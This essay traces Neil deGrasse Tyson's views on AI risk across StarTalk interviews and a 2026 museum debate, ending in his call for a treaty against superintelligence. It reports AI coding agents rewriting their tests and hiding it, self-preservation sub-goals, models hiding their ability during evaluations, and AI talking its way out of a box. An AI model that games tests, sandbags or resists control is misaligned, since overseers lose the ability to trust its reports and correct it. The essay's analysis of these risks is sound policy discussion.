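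Tyson said that astronomers already used AI as a tool, training it and then going to the beach while it worked. He added that they were "not working with AI with agency". That distinction was no longer reassuring by the 2026 debate, where Callison-Burch described AI agents that conduct research and Soares complained that a coding system told to pass some tests would sometimes rewrite the tests.

After the guests had gone, Tyson wished he could be as hopeful as Friedman, but he doubted that any country would restrain itself if others did not. He said the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons at about the time computers became good enough to calculate a test's results. They negotiated, he said, because they realised that neither could win a nuclear war, not because they thought the weapons were bad.

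### Adam Becker against the singularity

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology, thought the danger was instead the power of the billionaires who promise godlike AI and colonies on Mars. In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he dismissed the singularity as science fiction. He argued mainly that intelligence is not a single number that a machine can keep increasing, and that the exponential growth from which Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity in about 2045 has to end, because all exponential growth does.

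A quantity *x* grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, or d*x*/d*t* = *rx*. Becker's example was Moore's law, under which computer chips double in power every eighteen months or so. At that rate they become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years. But growth uses up energy, materials and money. A simple equation that accounts for these limits is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the largest value of *x* that the resources allow. While *x* is tiny compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, that term approaches zero and the curve flattens into an S shape. Becker said that chip companies had kept Moore's law going by spending more and more on each doubling. He said it was now over, since nobody can make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom.

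Tyson agreed only in part. He remembered when a computer that did simple arithmetic needed a whole room to keep it cool, and noted that laptops now run longer on a charge partly because their chips waste less power. Engineers could therefore get around a power shortage by building computers that need less power, which means raising *K* in the equation. Becker called the idea of a controllable AI god incoherent and said that it was not coming. Tyson's closing remarks left the possibility open. He compared an invention to a horse, which runs wild until somebody harnesses it, and said that people undervalue wisdom.

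Another podcast, Things I Know Nothing About, replied in *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity*. Its hosts attribute several arguments to Tyson that he does not make in the episode they are answering, but their answer to Becker is useful. They grant that each technology follows an S-curve, but say that a new technology tends to start before the old one's curve flattens, as happened when transistors followed vacuum tubes. They also ask whether the ceiling is above or below human intelligence.

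The second point matters more. No law guarantees that a new technology will arrive on time, but nothing in Becker's argument puts *K* anywhere near human ability. At the 2018 debate Tegmark said that the width of the birth canal limits the size of our brains, a limit that doesn't apply to data centres. Becker's point about intelligence doesn't rule out superintelligence either, since a machine could outperform people at every mental task even if no single scale could rank them. His argument is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's date of 2045, which depends on the curve staying exponential until then.

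## The 2026 debate and the call for a treaty against superintelligence

In March 2026 Tyson said that nobody should build superintelligence. Much of his argument had already come up at the end of February, in a *StarTalk* interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

### Geoffrey Hinton on StarTalk

Hinton spent much of the interview explaining how a neural network learns. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he starts with a network that has random connection strengths and shows it a picture of a bird. Calculus gives, for every connection at once, the small change that would raise the network's estimate that the picture shows a bird. After enough of these changes, the network can recognise birds that were not in its training pictures. People write the code that makes the changes, but the result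 is about a trillion numbers, and "nobody quite knows how they work".

Hinton had no good answer when Tyson asked where to install guardrails. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind the raters prefer. Hinton compared this to writing a huge program that you know is full of bugs and then trying to fix them all. If a company releases the model's connection strengths, anyone can quickly undo this training. When co-host Gary O'Reilly asked what a good approach would be, Hinton said that nobody knows.

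He then told them that AI had begun to deceive people. Systems that can set their own sub-goals soon adopt the sub-goal of keeping themselves running, as Yudkowsky and Omohundro had expected. He also described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the company's diesel cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests, in which a model hides some of its ability when a prompt looks like a test. In another example, researchers trained a model that was good at maths to give wrong answers. It could still produce the right ones, but it had learned that wrong answers were acceptable and began giving them on other subjects too. This result shows that training can go badly wrong, but it isn't evidence that the model had a plan. The Volkswagen effect is more worrying, because companies use tests to find out what a model can do.

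Tyson responded with his story about the box. He said that a few years earlier he would simply have locked it. Then he imagined the AI telling him that it had found a cure for a sick relative and only needed to get out to tell the doctors. "I'm letting them out of the box," he said. Sam Harris had used almost the same example on the podcast that changed Tyson's mind in 2018, though Tyson now told it as something he had worked out himself. Hinton agreed and compared people to three-year-olds in charge of an adult, who could take over by promising them free candy for a week.

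Hinton expected AI to surpass people at everything, one skill at a time. Tyson was less ready to accept this. He said he could still walk along a beach and find a new mollusc, and AI would know about it only if he put it online. He asked whether AI would come up with a new theory of the universe. Hinton thought it would, and Tyson replied, "That's not the answer I wanted from you."

Tyson had also suggested asking AI to redesign itself to use less energy, so that people could make more of it. Hinton told him that AI developing better AI was called the singularity, and Tyson asked why that would be bad. Musk had given him an answer to that question on the same programme eleven years earlier.

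O'Reilly asked whether countries would cooperate on guardrails. Hinton said they cooperate when their interests are aligned. In his view, they won't cooperate on fake election videos or cyberattacks, because they are doing these things to each other, but no government wants AI to take control away from people. He said that if the Chinese worked out how to prevent that, they would tell the Americans immediately. Tyson called this "the AI version of nuclear winter," but said a leader in a death cult might not mind if everybody died.

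### The panel on 17 March

The American Museum of Natural History sold out its 2026 Asimov debate, which Tyson hosted. When Chris Callison-Burch spoke of breakthroughs in science and medicine, Tyson called them "the silver lining of our extinction", then admitted that he should be more neutral.

The most alarming case came from Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the guest on the podcast about the box. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares had asked a Harvard audience six days earlier to imagine mad scientists breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs to control robots, factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first but should worry once the scientists showed progress.

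At the museum, Soares said that handing weapons to AI was not the main danger, since nobody had handed guns to humanity either. He said that 10,000 people left naked on the savanna would eventually develop nuclear weapons, and that AI companies are trying to automate that ability.

He thought the companies could not control what they were making, because they grow AI systems instead of programming them. His evidence was Anthropic's Claude Code, which sometimes rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. If you complain, it agrees that this isn't what you wanted, and then it may do it again and hide it better. Soares concluded that it doesn't lack information about what you want, and that training it to pass tests has given it a drive that nobody intended. A far more capable system with the wrong drives would remake the world for its own purposes, as humans did, and "we die as a side effect".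 It would not have to hate anyone. (The American Museum of Natural History's transcript prints the passage about the tests under Eric Schmidt's name. The speaker must be Soares, because Schmidt soon offers him a solution to "your problem of it deceiving you".)

Schmidt proposed telling the system that it has to do all the steps, and said it would then follow them. "Sometimes," said Soares. Schmidt complained that Soares was making an enormous number of assumptions and that his story needed discoveries nobody had made yet. Today's systems predict the next word, and people tell them what to aim for. This is a fair objection to the leap from a cheating program to the end of the world, but it does not explain the cheating, in which the program pursued a different aim from the one the user had given it.

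Schmidt was also confident about the future. He said there was plenty of evidence that people could contain and steer a superintelligence, but he did not describe any. He said that in the end "there will be AI that controls AI". Tyson asked what could go wrong. One problem is that the controlling AI has to be trustworthy. If it is weaker than the system it guards, it faces the same problem as Tyson with his box, and if it is just as strong, somebody has to align it first.

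Schmidt and Soares disagreed less than they seemed to. Schmidt's red line was recursive self-improvement, which Musk had also feared. At that point, Schmidt said, humanity would have to decide what to allow, and if AI was not shaped by human values, "we should stop and regulate it". Soares wanted to stop earlier because he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate. He compared it to engineers at a new nuclear plant saying that they had two crack teams, one trying to find out what was going on inside and the other measuring whether it was exploding.

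Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, was calmer because she saw no goals in these systems. She used "agent" to mean something that keeps pursuing its own goals over a long period, and she did not think a bigger network or more data would produce one. Engineers would have to build extra machinery around the model to let it remember things and act. She also thought people exaggerated how mysterious the systems are. She said we know the equation exactly, though writing it out would take a mile-high stack of paper.

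Tyson remarked that a mind is also just neurons firing. Another speaker, probably Soares although the transcript names Callison-Burch, similarly said that a house cat is only biochemistry and can't kill you, but "that doesn't mean that tigers are fake". Rush may well be right that agency takes extra engineering, but that is reassuring only if nobody does the engineering. Callison-Burch had already told the audience about agents that conduct research.

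Callison-Burch thought job losses were a much bigger problem than a Terminator, which he called speculative fiction. "No, it's not," said Tyson, who then said he was kidding. Callison-Burch was encouraged by the researchers working on alignment, which he compared to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. He recommended a talk by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, about the document she had written to govern Claude's behaviour. Soares had said earlier that nobody can encode three laws deep inside these systems. A written set of principles can still influence training, but it doesn't guarantee what the system learns from it.

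Kate Crawford and Latanya Sweeney were more concerned about the companies. Crawford said that the big technology firms were spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that a handful of unelected billionaires decided what to use it for. Some of the people who check the models' answers earn $2 a day. She also said that AI was already influencing decisions to kill in ongoing wars.

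Sweeney, who teaches technology and government at Harvard, had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. She said its staff were excellent at enforcing the law in physical shops but had no way to enforce it online. Facebook's algorithm had broken fair housing rules by showing some groups worse advertisements. Congress got involved and the company promised a fix, but her students found that the fix was worse than the original. She wanted AI systems to come with warranties, like household appliances.

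Soares did not dispute any of these harms. He argued that people who disagree about jobs or autonomous weapons still share an interest in not dying. That seems right, though the argument gives people who doubt the danger little reason to prioritize it.

### Tyson's closing argument

Tyson began his closing remarks with his usual point that people had absorbed every earlier advance, and he expected much more AI to be "folded into our lives" by 2030. Then he made an exception for AI that transcends all human intelligence, which he said might be closer than people think. "I have to agree with Nate," he said.

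Tyson then drew a comparison with the Cold War, which he is old enough to remember. He said that if the Soviet Union had launched its missiles, the United States would have retaliated and everybody would have died. Recognising this threat of mutual assured destruction had led people to negotiate cuts to their stockpiles. That gave him some confidence that people would also negotiate over AI "as those dangers become more and more real". They would keep the AI that produces new medicines, but he said of superintelligence that "that branch of AI is lethal" and that no one should build it. Everyone would have to agree to that by treaty.

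He finished with a story about the science fiction writer Ray Bradbury. A woman had asked Bradbury whether his apocalyptic stories described the future he expected. Bradbury replied that he wrote them so that people would know to avoid that future.

The quotation that spread online differs slightly from the museum's transcript. TechRadar quotes Tyson as saying "Nobody should build it" and calling treaties "the best we have as humans", while the museum has "No one should build it" and "the best we have is humans". The online version makes better sense, so the museum's transcriber probably misheard. More importantly, the shared excerpt leaves out Tyson's praise for the rest of AI, his agreement with Soares and his confidence that governments would act.

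That confidence is the weakest part of the argument. Governments feared nuclear war because they had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If Soares is right, the first clear proof that a superintelligence is lethal might come too late for a treaty. Smaller accidents could frighten governments sooner, but Tyson did not say what would be enough.

### How good the nuclear comparison is

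Mutual assured destruction is also an odd model for a ban. It deterred attack because both sides had built the weapons and could retaliate, and the treaties Tyson had in mind limited existing arsenals, whereas he wanted countries not to build superintelligence at all. An essay in Persuasion adds that people decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, while a superintelligence would be an agent pursuing its own objectives. A country that built one might destroy everybody without choosing to. This strengthens Tyson's case for a ban, but it also means deterrence would be of little use once a superintelligence existed.

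Soares claimed on stage that stopping the race to build smarter AI "would be easier than nuclear arms control". He pointed out that the world could keep its self-driving cars and drug discovery, and that even autonomous weapons could remain a separate debate. Scher, Abecassis and two other researchers at his institute propose a plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their plan would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

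There are good reasons to think Soares is right. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give one up. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power, and the spending Crawford described is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and limit how much computing power anyone puts into a single model.

TechRadar objected that AI is software, which "has a way of slipping across borders". Every country that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain uranium or plutonium, whereas a trained model is a file. Hinton told Tyson that you can destroy all the hardware and bring the model back later on new machines. A treaty would therefore have to stop the training, because controlling the copies afterwards would be close to hopeless. Even limits on training would weaken over time as researchers found ways to get the same ability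 from fewer chips, and a government could hide a data centre underground. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips run permitted AI. Sweeney's experience with Facebook suggests this would be difficult even with a company under American law.

It is also hard to say where Tyson's lethal branch begins. Soares and Schmidt agreed that large models develop unplanned abilities, so a treaty could not simply list the dangerous ones. It could ban models above a certain size, but Schmidt thought this would "stop all progress". He was exaggerating, because specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could continue, but a ban would hold general models, which now also help with science, near their present level. TechRadar described a dilemma in which acting too early could stifle progress and acting too late could make control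 impossible. If Soares is right, acting too late is worse, because people can resume research after a needless pause.

For these reasons I would not call a halt easier than arms control, though the first steps might be.

Whether rivals would agree to a treaty depends on whether they see the same danger. Suppose a government thinks that a superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with loss *L*, and would otherwise bring a benefit *B*. Building a superintelligence looks worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is nine times as large as the benefit, the government will want to build whenever it puts the risk below 10%. In a full nuclear war, *p* was close to 1 for both sides, and both knew it. People disagree about *p* for superintelligence, as Tyson's panel had just shown.

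The sum also leaves out what the other country might do. If a government expects its rival to build a superintelligence anyway, staying out leaves it with much of the risk and none of the benefit. Schmidt has written about this problem with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, which discusses their paper, the blogger thezvi says that even people who see no existential risk should recognise a threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing superintelligence. That threat gives a government reason both to want its rivals to stop and to build superintelligence before they do. Hinton was probably right that China would share a method for keeping AI under control, but a country gives up much less by sharing such a method than by agreeing not to build superintelligence.

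A treaty is meant to solve this problem by having each side stop only if the others do. Tyson was therefore sensible to insist that everyone agree, but that requirement also makes the treaty harder to get. He did not say what should happen to a country that refused.

### Reactions

Campaigners had been asking for something similar for months. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, who had sat on Tyson's 2018 panel, discussed a warning from Nobel laureates and celebrities the previous October. Tegmark also debated a ban with the policy writer Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, including the risk of a country imposing one alone. In May, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, was asked the title question in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Tyson brought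 this campaign a much larger audience and a reputation for not being easily alarmed, though he added no new argument.

TechRadar praised the clarity of Tyson's call for a treaty and thought it was not absurd to want one while superintelligence was still theoretical, because governments usually act after a technology has spread. Others thought he had embarrassed himself. gentic.news' *Neil DeGrasse Tyson Calls for International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence Development* reports that a commentator called kimmonismus posted the quotation with the words "How far the mighty have fallen", a sneer that gave no reason for thinking Tyson was wrong.

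### What Tyson said later in 2026

In May, *StarTalk* released a conversation with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft known as the father of virtual reality. In Pangambam's *StarTalk* transcript (2026), O'Reilly says people have "hawked" AI "as the potential doomsday for humankind" and asks whether it is. Lanier thought people were telling the wrong story about AI. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports him telling Tyson that a language model is like Wikipedia, a vast document made by many people, except that its contributors are less visible and mostly did not volunteer. Lanier also said that young, well-paid engineers who think they are the centre of the universe naturally believe they are making God.

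Lanier wants companies to pay the people whose data they use, an idea he calls "data dignity". It should appeal to Tyson, who has his own claim over pirated books. StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier* lists the problems with "mythologizing AI" among the subjects they discussed. Lanier had gone further in Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), where he argued that humanity had nothing to fear from AI.

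His description explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it does not address Soares's argument. Unlike Wikipedia, an AI agent acts, and knowing that people wrote its training data doesn't tell you what it will do. Tyson interviews many people he disagrees with, so having Lanier on the show is not evidence that he had stopped supporting the treaty.

At the end of August, Tyson joined a panel on *Fox News Saturday Night* for a game called "Neil or No Neil" and speculation about whether technology can surpass human intelligence. Fox News Radio headlined the segment "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem". He had suggested something similar to Hinton about energy, and had asked the March panel whether AI could solve our AI problems. The headline of a comedy segment is weak evidence that he meant this as a remedy for superintelligence, but if he did, the idea would be closer to Schmidt's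 position than to Soares's.

TMZ stopped Tyson in New York on 17 September, after warnings from two AI researchers that month. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

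According to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), Tyson acknowledged AI's "risk of taking us all over" but stressed that it had many good uses. He wanted guardrails on the "edge" of AI, and called on the heads of AI companies and world leaders to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". TMZ presented his remarks as a message to people worried about AI to slow down, and wrote that he did not want to shut AI down.

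Most of this repeats what he said in March, when he also wanted to keep the useful AI and thought that only the most advanced kind could destroy us. His remedy is vaguer, though. A guardrail at an edge could mean a ban, since it stops you going over, but AI companies also use the word for the filters on products they sell. TMZ does not report him mentioning a treaty or repeating that no one should build superintelligence. He may have just been brief with a reporter in the street, and none of his reported remarks retract the March call.
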